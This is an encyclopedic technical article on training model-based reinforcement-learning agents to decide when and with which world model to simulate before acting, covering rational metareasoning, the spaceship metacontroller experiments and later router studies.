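# Learned metacontrol of imagination in model-based agents

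## Deciding whether to simulate or act: the problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Some agents have a model of their environment and can use it to simulate an action before taking it. Each simulation takes time or processing power, and simulation helps more in some situations than in others. Learned metacontrol of imagination means training an agent to ration simulation by deciding in each case whether to simulate again or act. In some systems, the agent also decides which model to run and what to simulate next. "Imagination" here means running a model on actions the agent has not taken, and does not imply that the agent has subjective experience.

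### Agents, models and rollouts

Suppose a robot has one throw to land a ball on a target. The *state* describes the situation at a given moment, including the positions of the ball, the target and any obstacles. The *action* is the direction and force of the throw. A *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *reward* is a number the agent receives from the environment after an action, and the agent tries to maximize the total reward over time, called the *return*. For tasks with a target, researchers often use a *loss* instead, such as the distance by which the ball misses, which the agent tries to minimize.

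A *model-free* agent learns its policy directly from experience. The robot throws thousands of balls and shifts towards the throws that went well. A *model-based* agent also has a *world model*, a function that predicts the next state, and sometimes the reward, from a state and an action. Engineers may write this function by hand, or the agent may learn it from data. The agent can feed a predicted state back into the model with another action to predict the state after that. A sequence of these imagined actions and predicted states is a *rollout*. A learned model makes errors, and in a long rollout each error becomes part of the input to the next prediction.

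An agent can use such a model during training or just before acting. During training, it can generate imagined experience and train its policy on it as if it were real. Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, works this way. Simulating just before acting, in order to choose that one action, is called *decision-time planning*. The word "planning" alone can refer to either use. McGill University's *Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of course slides, applies it to any improvement of a policy or value function through a model (a value function estimates the return to expect from a state). The difference matters here because decision-time planning delays every decision, including the easy ones, whereas an agent that simulates only for training has finished simulating before anyone uses it.

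In a decision-time agent, a *controller* proposes an action, and a *manager* chooses whether to execute it or test it in a model first. If the agent has several models, each one is called an *expert*. A *ponder step* is one round of proposing an action, consulting a model and storing the result. The simplest design, a *fixed-budget agent*, has no manager and runs the same number of simulations before every action. It is the natural baseline.

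### The choice of computations as a decision problem

The manager's choice has the same form as the choices that reinforcement learning already handles, and the idea of treating computations as decisions is much older than deep learning. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968, when Matheson noted that decision theory could govern the choice of computations and I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later stated the sequential version in work published between 1988 and 1991, and applied it to Othello. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, gives the ideal rule. The value of a computation is how much it improves the final choice, minus the utility lost to the time it takes. The agent keeps performing the computation with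 the highest value until every remaining value is negative, then acts.

Hay and colleagues turn this into a precise object, the *meta-level decision problem*. Its parts are these:

- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far. At the start the list is empty.
- An action is either one of the available computations or a special action, "stop and act".
- A computation costs a fixed amount and adds its result to the list. The agent does not know the result in advance, only how likely each result is given the earlier ones.
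- Stopping ends the problem and pays the expected utility of whichever real action now looks best.

The external situation stands still throughout: only the agent's information changes. The fixed cost is a simplification too, as the paper acknowledges. With those assumptions, the worth of any stopping policy comes down to the expected quality of the final decision minus the price of a computation times the number performed. Written as a loss, with $N$ for the number of ponder steps and $\tau$ for the *computation price* of one step, it is

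$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \tau N .$$

The *task loss* measures how badly the throw went, and the *total loss* adds a penalty for each step taken. The task loss and the penalties must be in the same units, so $\tau$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and effort. If the models have different penalties, the second term becomes the sum of the penalties for the steps taken.

Existing search methods had not solved this problem. By 2012 the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random continuations of a game, and UCT, a rule for choosing which continuation to try next. UCT comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hay and colleagues argue that choosing what to simulate is not a bandit problem. A gambler loses money on every bad pull, so it makes sense to avoid machines that look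 poor. Simulating a poor move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and may be more useful if it could change the decision. Bandit theory also assumes an endless series of pulls, so it doesn't address when to stop, and a programmer has to set the limit on simulations.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot's expected task loss is 0.50 with no simulation and falls to 0.30, 0.20, 0.16 and then 0.15 as it simulates more throws. The table adds a penalty for simulation to these losses, at two different rates.

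| Simulations | Task loss | Total loss at τ = 0.05 | Total loss at τ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | **0.170** |

With the higher penalty of 0.05 per simulation, the robot should stop after two simulations, because the third improves the throw by only 0.04. With the lower penalty, even the fourth is worth running, though it improves the throw by only 0.01.

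A manager is useful only when situations differ. If every throw followed this curve, an engineer could read the best number of simulations off the table and build a fixed-budget agent. Suppose instead that half the throws follow the curve above, and the other half are so easy that the loss is 0.10 however often the robot simulates. At τ = 0.05, the best fixed budget is one or two simulations, and either gives an average total loss of 0.25. A robot that acts at once on easy throws and simulates twice on hard ones averages 0.20. To achieve this lower loss, the robot must be able to tell the two kinds apart, from the scene or from the results of its first simulations.

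### Why one step of foresight is too little

One rule that needs little computation is to simulate once more only if the next simulation alone would lower the total, which is the loss plus τ for each simulation. This rule works for the losses in the table. It fails if the losses after zero, one and two simulations are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, with τ = 0.05. One simulation would raise the total from 0.50 to 0.55, so an agent following the rule acts immediately, even though two simulations would lower the total to 0.30.

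Cases like this, in which the first simulation has no value by itself, arise easily. Suppose a robot has a reliable throw that hits 70% of the time and a new throw whose hit rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each simulation of the new throw returns a hit or a miss. Under the standard Bayesian update that Hay and colleagues use for such cases, the estimated hit rate starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one simulated hit. That is still below 70%, so no single simulation can change the robot's choice, and its value under the one-step rule is zero. After two hits in a row, the estimate is 3/4 and the robot should switch. This happens one time in three and raises the chance of a hit by 0.05, for an average gain of about 0.017. A robot that stops after a first miss runs one and a half simulations on average, so starting is worthwhile if the penalty per simulation, measured in hit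 probability, is below about 0.011.

Russell and Wefald knew of the rule. Hay and colleagues, who call it the *myopic policy*, prove that whenever it would compute, the optimal policy would too, but that the optimal policy may also compute when the myopic policy would stop. A correct valuation has to include what later computations could add. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation on the assumption that the agent continues optimally afterwards, and subtracts the cost of the whole sequence.

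Computing that optimal continuation exactly is hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, derived hardness results for three settings that most practical systems of this kind would have to handle. However, Hay and colleagues show that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the loss that one computation adds. If perfect information would cut the robot's loss by 0.50 and each simulation adds 0.05, the expected number of simulations is at most ten. This bound applies only to the average, and they also construct a case in which the evidence can keep cancelling out, so no finite limit covers every run.

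An agent can avoid the exact calculation by learning the stopping policy from experience. It tries different amounts of simulation, observes the total loss each time, and shifts towards the choices that led to lower loss.

### Training a manager by reinforcement

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which asks how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. A count of simulations does not move slightly, since the agent takes either two or three. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, met this obstacle in their metacontroller and turned to REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The manager outputs a probability for each option and samples one. When the episode ends, the rule adjusts the manager's parameters $\theta$ by

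$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\sum_n \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k_n \mid h_n).$$

Here $k_n$ is the choice sampled at step $n$, $h_n$ is the history up to that point, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of the choice. The gradient points in the direction that makes the sampled choice more likely. $G$ is the return, here the negative of the total loss; $b$ is a reference level, often the average return; and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The update makes the sampled choices more likely if the episode's return is above $b$ and less likely if it is below.

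With the losses that defeated the myopic rule, an episode with two simulations returns −0.30 and one with none returns −0.50. Against a reference of −0.40, the longer episode is better by 0.10, and both of its simulations receive credit, including the first, which gained nothing by itself. The agent doesn't need a formula for the value of a computation, but it must have tried two simulations in a row often enough for the pattern to stand out from sampling noise.

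That is a real difficulty early in training. The controller still proposes poor actions, simulation seems to bring nothing but charges, and the manager can settle into always acting at once. From then on it collects no further evidence about simulating, even as the controller improves. The usual remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the manager for keeping its choices random:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda H, \qquad H = -\sum_k \pi(k \mid h)\log \pi(k \mid h).$$

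The entropy $H$ is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward for that randomness. Hamrick and colleagues added an entropy term for this reason.

The bonus can make a manager simulate needlessly even if it has correctly learned what simulations are worth, because training rewards it for staying undecided. Suppose that acting now is better than simulating by 0.05 in a single two-way choice. The policy that maximises $J$ simulates about 44% of the time with $\lambda$ = 0.2, but under 1% of the time with $\lambda$ = 0.01.

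### Two forerunners

Researchers had used neural networks on parts of this problem before 2017. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990), Schmidhuber paired a controller network with a model network that learned to predict the controller's future inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals that served as rewards. Both networks were recurrent, meaning they carried information from one time step to the next. He trained the controller by passing gradients back through the model's predictions. On a pole-balancing task that gave the controller no information about speeds, the average time to failure was about 25 steps before training, and after a few hundred trials some runs passed 1,000 steps. The best results came from a perfect, hand-built model. Schmidhuber also described a deadlock in which the controller repeats one action and the model never learns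 what the alternatives would do. A companion report used the same pair of networks for look-ahead planning. The system in the 1990 paper did not decide how much to simulate.

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) studies that decision without a world model. A recurrent network normally performs one update per input. Graves let it perform several, and after each update a "halting unit" produced a number between 0 and 1. The network moved on once these numbers added up to nearly 1, and its output was the average of the intermediate outputs, weighted by these numbers. Averaging instead of sampling gave the method usable gradients without the noise of REINFORCE. Training minimised the prediction error plus τ times a "ponder cost", which closely tracks the number of updates. This loss has the same form as the total loss above.

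The gains depended heavily on the task. Networks with a single update were wrong almost 40% of the time when determining whether a 64-element vector contained an odd number of ones, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation and a computation penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5%. At intermediate penalties, the number of updates grew roughly in line with the number of bits to check. In sorting, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Prediction of the next character in Wikipedia text improved very little.

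Graves reports two problems with the penalty on computation. An earlier version penalized the *expected* number of updates, and the networks learned to give the last update a tiny weight, so that it barely added to the penalty, and an output so large that it still dominated the average. Penalizing the number of updates actually run fixed this. The second problem, which remained unsolved, was that results were quite sensitive to τ, and Graves had no principled way to choose it unless error and computing time already shared a common unit, such as money.

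## The imagination-based metacontroller: when to stop simulating

Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a manager to choose how long to simulate before a single action. In their test problem, a spaceship can fire its thrusters once and must then coast past several planets to a target. Before firing, the agent can try up to ten candidate burns in a model, with a penalty of τ for each try. Because the agent makes only one real decision per episode, the manager is easy to compare with a fixed number of tries.

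### The spaceship task

Each scene contains the ship, at rest, and between one and five planets that never move. The ship must meet its mothership in exactly 11 time steps. The action is the force of the burn, which can point in any direction and take any strength up to a maximum. At each step the simulator computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\sum_p \mathbf{F}_p - d\,\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{c}}{m}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \epsilon\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} + \epsilon\,\mathbf{a}.$$

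Here $\mathbf{F}_p$ is the gravitational pull of planet $p$, and $m$, $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the ship's mass, position and velocity. The thruster force $\mathbf{c}$ is zero after the first step. The step size $\epsilon$ is 0.05, and $d$ = 0.1 adds slight drag.

Gravity strongly affects the ship's path. Every scene has a sun with a mass of 100 units. With the paper's constants, a ship 200 units from that sun would move about 340 units in 11 steps, even if the pull stayed at its initial strength. The ship starts only 150 to 250 units from its target, so aiming straight at the target rarely works. The agent needs a burn that combines with gravity to bring the ship to the target, and a small change in the burn can move the end point a long way if the path passes close to a planet.

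The task loss is the mean squared error between the ship's final position and the target. Hamrick and colleagues draw the target as a bullseye, with a loss of 0.15 at the outer edge and 0.03 or less at the centre. The agent sees the whole scene, including every mass and position. They generated 100,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes for each number of planets.

### The loop

The agent has a controller, a manager, a memory and one or more experts. The memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network designed to hold information over many steps. An episode runs as follows:

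1. The memory starts empty. The manager reads the scene and samples one of its options, which are to execute or to ponder with a particular expert. The controller reads the same scene and proposes a burn.
2. If the manager chose to execute, the ship fires with the proposed burn and the episode ends.
3. If the manager chose an expert, that expert takes the scene and the proposed burn and returns an "opinion", which in these experiments is a prediction of the ship's path or final position.
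4. The memory adds the manager's choice, the burn and the opinion to its summary of the episode so far, a vector of 100 numbers.
5. The manager samples its next option from the scene and the new summary, the controller proposes a new burn from the same information, and the loop returns to step 2.

The manager chooses without seeing the controller's latest proposal, because both work from the same history at the same time. The burn that the ship executes is therefore always a new proposal, which no expert has evaluated. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that consulting experts lets an agent make sure an action is not disastrous before executing it, but this loop doesn't guarantee that. The controller may repeat an earlier burn whose outcome it has seen, but it doesn't have to.

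The same group had already built the loop without a manager in *Imagination-Based Decision Making with Physical Models in Deep Neural Networks* (Hamrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), where the agent ran a preset number of ponder steps before every burn. They also noted that Graves's adaptive computation time does not suit the problem, because it outputs a weighted average of the network's intermediate answers rather than the best one. Two burns might both reach the target by passing a planet on opposite sides, and their average could send the ship straight at the planet.

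### The manager's decision problem

The manager's objective is to minimize the total loss, which is the task loss plus a penalty for each ponder step. The penalty can differ between experts. In its version of the meta-level decision problem, the state consists of the target, the scene and the history of choices, burns and opinions. The manager never sets the burn itself, but because the controller and the experts are deterministic, its choices fully determine the final burn for a given scene.

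Unlike the agent in Hay and colleagues' formulation, the metacontroller does not have the probabilities of a computation's possible results, and when it stops, it executes whatever the controller proposes next. The value of a ponder step therefore depends on how well the controller can use the result. This ability changes throughout training, so the value the manager is trying to learn changes too.

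### The interaction network as a world model

In the one-expert experiments, Hamrick and colleagues gave the agent one of three models. The "true simulation" expert is an exact copy of the environment's physics. The other two, an ordinary feedforward network and an *interaction network*, learn from data. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the interaction network in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (2016).

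An interaction network treats a scene as a set of objects and relations between them, and makes its prediction with two learned functions:

$$e_{ij} = f_R(o_i, o_j, r_{ij}), \qquad p_j = f_O\Big(o_j,\; x_j,\; \sum_i e_{ij}\Big).$$

The function $f_R$ takes the states of a sender $o_i$ and a receiver $o_j$, along with any properties of their relation $r_{ij}$, such as the stiffness of a spring. Its output $e_{ij}$ represents the sender's effect on the receiver. The network adds up the effects on object $j$. The function $f_O$ combines this sum with the object's own state and any outside influence $x_j$, such as a thruster, and outputs a prediction $p_j$, here the object's velocity at the next step.

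The network applies the same $f_R$ to every pair and the same $f_O$ to every object, so anything it learns about gravity from one pair of bodies applies to all the others. An ordinary network receives the whole scene as one long list of numbers and has to learn the effect of each body on every other body separately.

Battaglia and colleagues measured the difference on systems of six bodies that attract one another. The interaction network predicted the next velocity with a mean squared error of 0.25, against 79 for an ordinary network. Assuming that every body keeps its current velocity gave an error of 82, so the ordinary network had learned almost nothing about gravity. Without $f_R$, the interaction network's error rose to 76. The full network also worked on systems of three and twelve bodies without retraining, and on the three-body systems it beat a network trained on that size.

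Battaglia and colleagues trained the network only on single steps, but it could run for thousands of steps and produce motion that usually looked realistic. The simulated bodies still drifted from their true paths, because tiny errors in such systems grow quickly. A spaceship agent needs the correct end point, not just a plausible path, so it benefits from having to predict only 11 steps.

The comparison between the two learned experts in the spaceship task does not isolate the effect of the interaction network's structure. Hamrick and colleagues trained the interaction network to predict the ship's velocity at every step of the flight. The ordinary network was smaller and predicted only the final position, so it also had much less to learn from in each episode.

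### How the parts learn

All the parts train at the same time. The experts learn by supervised learning. After each flight, the training procedure compares the experts' predictions for the executed burn with what happened. Hamrick and colleagues report that the experts converged quickly, much faster than the rest of the network.

The controller needs a gradient, a measure of how the task loss would change if the burn changed slightly, but a real environment returns only an outcome. In their 2016 paper, Hamrick and colleagues took gradients directly from the simulator, which they acknowledged was a strong assumption. The 2017 agent instead used a *critic*, a differentiable model that estimates the task loss of a burn. The critic was an interaction network trained in the same way as the experts, except in the experiments with the true simulator, where the simulator also served as the critic.

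The gradient runs backwards from the critic to the final burn, then through the memory and the expert's opinion to the previous proposal, and so on to the first. Because the task loss depends only on the final burn, training rewards early proposals for producing opinions that help the controller later, whether or not the proposals themselves are accurate. A first burn that misses the target can still help if its simulated path shows how gravity bends the ship's course.

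The manager learns by REINFORCE from the total loss. The controller's gradient treats the manager's sampled choices as constants, so the controller and the manager can be trained separately.

When the manager and controller train together, the untrained controller gains nothing from opinions, which pushes the manager towards always acting immediately. The controller and memory can learn to use opinions only in episodes that contain some, so if the manager stops pondering, they cannot learn to benefit from it. Hamrick and colleagues countered this with an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.2.

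Each agent trained for 100,000 updates on batches of 1,000 scenes, or about a thousand passes through the training set. The penalty τ is not one of the manager's inputs, so a manager trained with one value of τ cannot adjust to another. The experiments used 21 separately trained agents, one for τ = 0 and one for each of 20 values from 0.00004 to 0.4.

### What simulation is worth with a fixed budget

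Hamrick and colleagues first trained agents without a manager, each with a fixed budget of zero to ten ponder steps. The table gives the best results on the five-planet scenes. The last column comes from the 2016 version of the agents, whose training differed somewhat. In that column, a ship succeeded if it came within a small radius of the target.

| Model used before acting | Lowest average task loss (2017) | Highest success rate (2016) |
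|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 15.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.375 | 32.9% |
| Interaction network | 0.117 | 80.8% |
| True simulator | 0.0683 | 87.0% |

An agent that never simulates usually misses by a wide margin. Simulating with the interaction network reduces the loss to a fifth of that agent's, nearly as low as with the real physics. Even the ordinary network, which is a poor model, cuts the loss by about a third.

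Part of the gain over the agent with no simulation could come from size, since adding an expert and a memory adds parameters, as Hamrick and colleagues point out. But performance also tended to improve from one ponder step to two, which adds no parameters. They describe the agent with no simulation as model-free, but this is true only of how it acts, because its controller also learned from gradients through a model of the physics. The first row of the table therefore shows the effect of leaving out simulation when the agent acts, not when it trains.

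In the 2016 experiments, 13% of the ships still missed when the controller had the true simulator and up to ten tries. Since the simulator made no errors, the misses must have come from how the controller searched for a burn and used the simulation results.

On scenes with one or two planets, agents with either of the two good models gained little after two or three ponder steps. With four or five planets, they needed at least five to eight. On a mixture of such scenes, a manager can therefore do better than any fixed budget by adjusting the number of steps to each scene.

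### What the manager adds

On the five-planet scenes, the metacontroller's total loss was 11% below that of the best fixed-budget agent with the interaction network, and 15% below with the true simulator. In the text of the paper, Hamrick and colleagues describe these figures as medians over the tested simulation penalties, but in a caption they call them averages. The metacontroller had the lower loss at almost every penalty.

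The baseline is a demanding one. For each price, they worked out the total loss of every fixed budget on the test scenes and compared the metacontroller with whichever came out lowest. In practice, a designer would have to choose the budget before seeing the test results. Finding the best budget also means training a separate agent for each candidate, eleven in this case, while the metacontroller finds a suitable number of steps in the course of one training run. (It still needs suitable learning rates, which Hamrick and colleagues searched for separately at each price.)

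The penalty per simulation step, τ, varies widely. At its highest value, 0.4, one simulation lowers the total loss only if it brings the average loss from 0.583 to below 0.183. If an interaction-network agent needs eight steps to reach its best loss of 0.117, those steps reduce the loss by 0.466, an average of about 0.058 per step. When τ is above 0.058, that agent does worse than one that fires without simulating. At the seven lowest values of τ, all ten permitted steps together add less than 0.005 to the total loss, so saving steps can make almost no difference.

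Hamrick and colleagues also checked whether the manager varied its effort from scene to scene. They measured the difficulty of a scene by the loss of the agent that never simulates, and plotted it against the number of ponder steps that the metacontroller took with the interaction network:

| Price τ | Extra ponder steps per unit of difficulty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.06 | 1.53 | 0.48 |
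| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The manager simulated more on harder scenes under all three simulation penalties, and Hamrick and colleagues report confidence intervals for the correlations that all exclude zero. The effect is moderate, with difficulty, measured this way, accounting for 8% to 28% of the variation in the number of steps (the squared correlations). The rest is not necessarily due to mistakes by the manager, which samples its choices at random. The measure of difficulty is also crude, since a scene that is hard for an agent without simulation may become easy after a single informative try.

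### Why stopping early helps even when simulation is free

When the penalty per simulation step was very low, the metacontroller achieved a lower *task* loss than every fixed-budget agent. The improvement came from better burns, not from savings in computation. This is surprising because, with no penalty on simulation, an agent would seem to do best by always using all ten steps, and a manager could at best match the ten-step agent.

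Hamrick and colleagues explain this by how the loop ends. Suppose the controller's second proposal lands almost on the target in simulation. A ten-step agent must still make eight more proposals for the expert and then a final one for the ship, and only the final one counts. To benefit from its early success, the agent has to keep the good burn in the memory's 100 numbers through eight more updates and then reproduce it. Learning to do this is harder than learning to find the burn, and fixed-budget agents with many steps did train less reliably. The metacontroller can stop right after the good simulation, and then has to reproduce the burn only once.

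The result supports flexible stopping, but it also points to a weakness in the baseline. A fixed-budget agent could keep a list of the burns it had simulated and execute the one with the best predicted outcome. It would then have nothing to remember, and with the true simulator, extra steps could never make its choice worse. Hamrick and colleagues did not include such an agent, so some of the 11% and 15% advantage may come from fixing a problem that a few lines of ordinary code would also fix. The experiments can't show how much. When the penalty per simulation step is low, this could be most of the advantage, because using fewer steps saves little. The link between difficulty and effort is better evidence that the manager had learned to ration simulation, since a manager that had learned only a good average number of steps would not show it.

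### Where the manager falls short

When the penalty for simulating was high, the metacontroller sometimes simulated too much, which Hamrick and colleagues attribute to the entropy bonus. They proposed gradually reducing the bonus to zero during training, but left this to future work. They also attribute to the bonus some of the problems in a further experiment, in which the manager also had to choose between two experts.

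Hamrick and colleagues set the penalty τ by hand rather than deriving it from measured time or energy. The single-expert experiments use the same range of penalties for an interaction network, which computes a whole trajectory, and for an ordinary network, which predicts only the final position. The total loss also omits the computation done by the manager, controller and memory, which run at every step. These networks are small, and the omission probably matters little in this task, but a larger manager could use up some of the computation it was meant to save.

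The task also strongly favours the method. The agent sees everything relevant, so it never has to simulate under uncertainty about the planets' positions or masses. The test scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes. The scene doesn't change while the agent computes, so a delay has no effect beyond the penalty for computation. The agent also acts only once, so it never has to divide its simulations among several decisions. It cannot make a small correction halfway through the flight, which would be an obvious alternative to simulating more at the start in a real spacecraft. Hamrick and colleagues expected the approach to extend to sequences of actions, but did not test this.

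The headline figures cover only the two good models. Hamrick and colleagues left the ordinary network out of the main comparison because, with it as the expert, the metacontroller performed very poorly on average on the five-planet scenes and varied a great deal between training runs with different computation penalties. In *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, a review that compares such agents with human thought, Hamrick (2019) observes that almost all planning algorithms assume a mostly accurate model. She counts the metacontroller among the methods that do address model error, but considers it unclear how well these methods work when the error is severe. People seem to get a lot from a handful of rough and possibly very inaccurate simulations, whereas the metacontroller managed with a handful only when they were accurate.

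## Choosing which model to consult and how far to trust it

With a single expert, the manager in the spaceship task only had to decide when to stop simulating. Hamrick and colleagues also trained managers that chose between two experts at every ponder step, the accurate interaction network and the much poorer ordinary network. The results were much weaker than with one expert.

### A good expert and a poor one

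Each expert had its own penalty per ponder step, either zero or one of six values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00004 to 0.2. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents across the 49 possible pairs of penalties. The managers took fewer steps when penalties were high. They consulted the interaction network more often than the ordinary one, except for a few pairs in which the interaction network's penalty was far higher.

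Only 9% of the trained metacontrollers with two experts achieved a lower total loss than the best fixed-budget agent. With the interaction network as its only expert, the metacontroller had beaten that baseline at almost every penalty for consulting the expert. An ideal manager could ignore the second expert and do no worse, so the problem must lie in what the agents learned.

Hamrick and colleagues put part of the blame on the entropy bonus, and a short calculation gives the size of its effect. Let $v_k$ be the value of option $k$ (minus the total loss to expect after choosing it) and $\lambda$ the weight of the bonus. The manager then does best by choosing each option with a probability proportional to $e^{v_k/\lambda}$, a rule called a softmax. If there are two options and one is worse by $\Delta$, the manager should still choose the worse one with probability

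$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\lambda}} .$$

At the weight used in these experiments, $\lambda$ = 0.2, an option that is worse by 0.2 still gets 27% of the choices. That gap is large for this task, larger than the whole task loss of the best interaction-network agent. Smaller gaps have little effect on the choices. The best average losses with the two networks differ by 0.258, or about 0.03 per step over eight steps, and at $\Delta$ = 0.03 the ideal manager under this bonus would consult the poor expert 46% of the time.

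The explanation also accounts for why adding a second expert made things worse, even though one-expert managers did well with the same bonus. Suppose that acting now is best and that consulting any expert is worse by 0.2. A manager with one expert consults it needlessly 27% of the time, but a manager with two does so 42% of the time, because each extra option takes its own share of the probability. The harm is greater if the bonus adds up over an episode, because every ponder step leads to another choice that earns a bonus. With useless experts, a penalty of 0.2 per step and a limit of ten steps, the ideal manager would waste 0.6 steps on average with one expert and 2.4 with two.

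The arithmetic therefore supports the explanation, but Hamrick and colleagues did not retrain the agents with a smaller bonus, which would have tested it directly.

They also note that one expert was better throughout, which left little to gain from choosing. In 28 of the 49 pairs of per-step penalties, the ordinary network's penalty is at least as high as the interaction network's, so there is hardly any reason to consult the ordinary network. When the interaction network's penalty is about 0.0066 or less, even ten steps with it add at most 0.066 to a task loss of about 0.117, and the total is still far below 0.375, the ordinary network's best loss when its steps carry no penalty. These two cases leave at most 11 pairs in which the ordinary network could be the better main expert.

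A fairer test needs experts that are each better on some inputs. Suppose expert A leads to a loss of 0.1 on half the scenes and 0.3 on the rest, and expert B does the reverse. Always using the same expert gives an average loss of 0.2, and a manager that always picks the right one gets 0.1. The manager also needs information about which expert suits the scene before it runs a simulation. Without that information, no amount of training can bring its average loss below 0.2.

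### When each option is better somewhere

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) builds the first of these conditions into its experiment. A manager chooses between a reactive policy, which acts at once, and a planner that searches a short, medium or long way ahead. The reactive policy learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks, so it acts well on those and may fail on the rest. The planner works on all the tasks but takes time.

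A reactive action takes one unit of time. A plan of $k$ actions takes $0.5k$ units to compute and $k$ to execute, and the agent carries out the whole plan before it chooses again. The manager receives the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and an uncertainty score from the reactive policy, along with the same three values for its last few choices. The reactive policy consists of four separately trained networks, and the score is high when they disagree or are unsure. The manager does not receive the raw scene, because it could then fail on unfamiliar scenes just as the reactive policy does.

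The table shows the average time to finish a task, including planning.

| Task | Learned choice | Best single option | Reactive share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 44% |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 77% |
| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 51% |
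| Steering freely past obstacles | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 20% |

The manager beat each individual option on all five tasks, by a wide margin on two of them. Without the uncertainty score, the average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8, and without the record of recent choices it rose to 43.5.

Labiosa and Hanna compared the manager only with agents that always use the same option. They did not test a simple rule, such as planning whenever the uncertainty score passes a threshold, so the results show that mixing the options helps but not that a manager has to learn how to mix them. The manager's choice of how far to plan was also less refined than its choice of whether to plan. When the penalty for planning increased, the manager planned less often, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed roughly the same.

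All the planners also share one perfect model of the world, so the manager chooses how much to search but never has to judge whether a model that needs less compute is accurate enough.

### Cheap and expensive versions of one world model

*Does Depth Survive Composition, and Can a Router Use It?* (Sivasankar, 2026) comes closest to a modern version of the two-expert experiment. Its world model is a neural network of twelve stacked blocks that can output a prediction after any even number of blocks. The network therefore contains six models that require different amounts of computation, and running all twelve blocks takes 5.6 times as much as stopping after two. Sivasankar trained it on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and measured its error over ten-step rollouts.

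The full network was not always the most accurate version. On three tasks, a shallower version gave more accurate rollouts in all eight training runs. Across all nine tasks, some shallower version came closer to the truth than the full network on 40% to 91% of single steps. Each version was therefore better on some inputs, which a fair test requires.

To see how much a manager could gain, Sivasankar first used a selector with hindsight, which uses the true next state to pick the version whose prediction was closest. Its error was 10% to 37% lower than that of any mixture of fixed depths with the same average computation. It also beat the best fixed schedules, which set a depth in advance for each step of the rollout, by 8% to 28%.

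None of the three trained managers (called routers in this work) captured that gain:

- One router estimates how large the full network's error will be and uses more blocks when it expects a large error. It ended up within 5% of the fixed mixtures on every task. Its estimates did track the error, but a step that is hard for the full network may be just as hard for the others, so the estimate doesn't indicate which version to use.
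- Another predicts the error of each version separately. It beat the fixed mixtures by 4% to 12% on six tasks but never beat the best fixed schedule. It had learned when in a rollout to use more blocks, which a schedule can do without looking at the state. At single steps, it named the best version no more often than a guesser who always names the most common winner.
- A router trained directly on rollout error did no better than the fixed mixtures on any task.

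The router that predicts each version's error learns by supervised training, with no entropy bonus, and still fails. This suggests that removing the bonus would not be enough for a manager to choose well between models.

Sivasankar suspects that most of the selector's advantage comes from hindsight. Suppose two forecasters each have an error of 1 or 3, at random and independently. Each has an average error of 2, but picking the better forecast afterwards lowers the average to 1.5. No manager could achieve any of that 25% reduction by choosing in advance. Something similar may happen with six versions of a network whose errors are partly random. A larger router, more data or other inputs might still do better. One untested input is the disagreement between the versions, which resembles the uncertainty score that helped a lot in Labiosa and Hanna's experiments.

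*Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with a wheeled robot. A trained manager uses the robot's laser scan to set the time steps of a hand-built motion model. Shorter steps make the predicted path more accurate but require more computation. The baseline was an earlier system with a fixed, hand-designed schedule that uses short steps for the near future and longer ones after that. On the 50 hardest simulated courses, the robot reached the goal in 95.8% of runs with the learned settings and 79.6% with the schedule. On two physical courses, both systems succeeded in all eight runs, but the learned settings cut the average time from 90 to 65 seconds.

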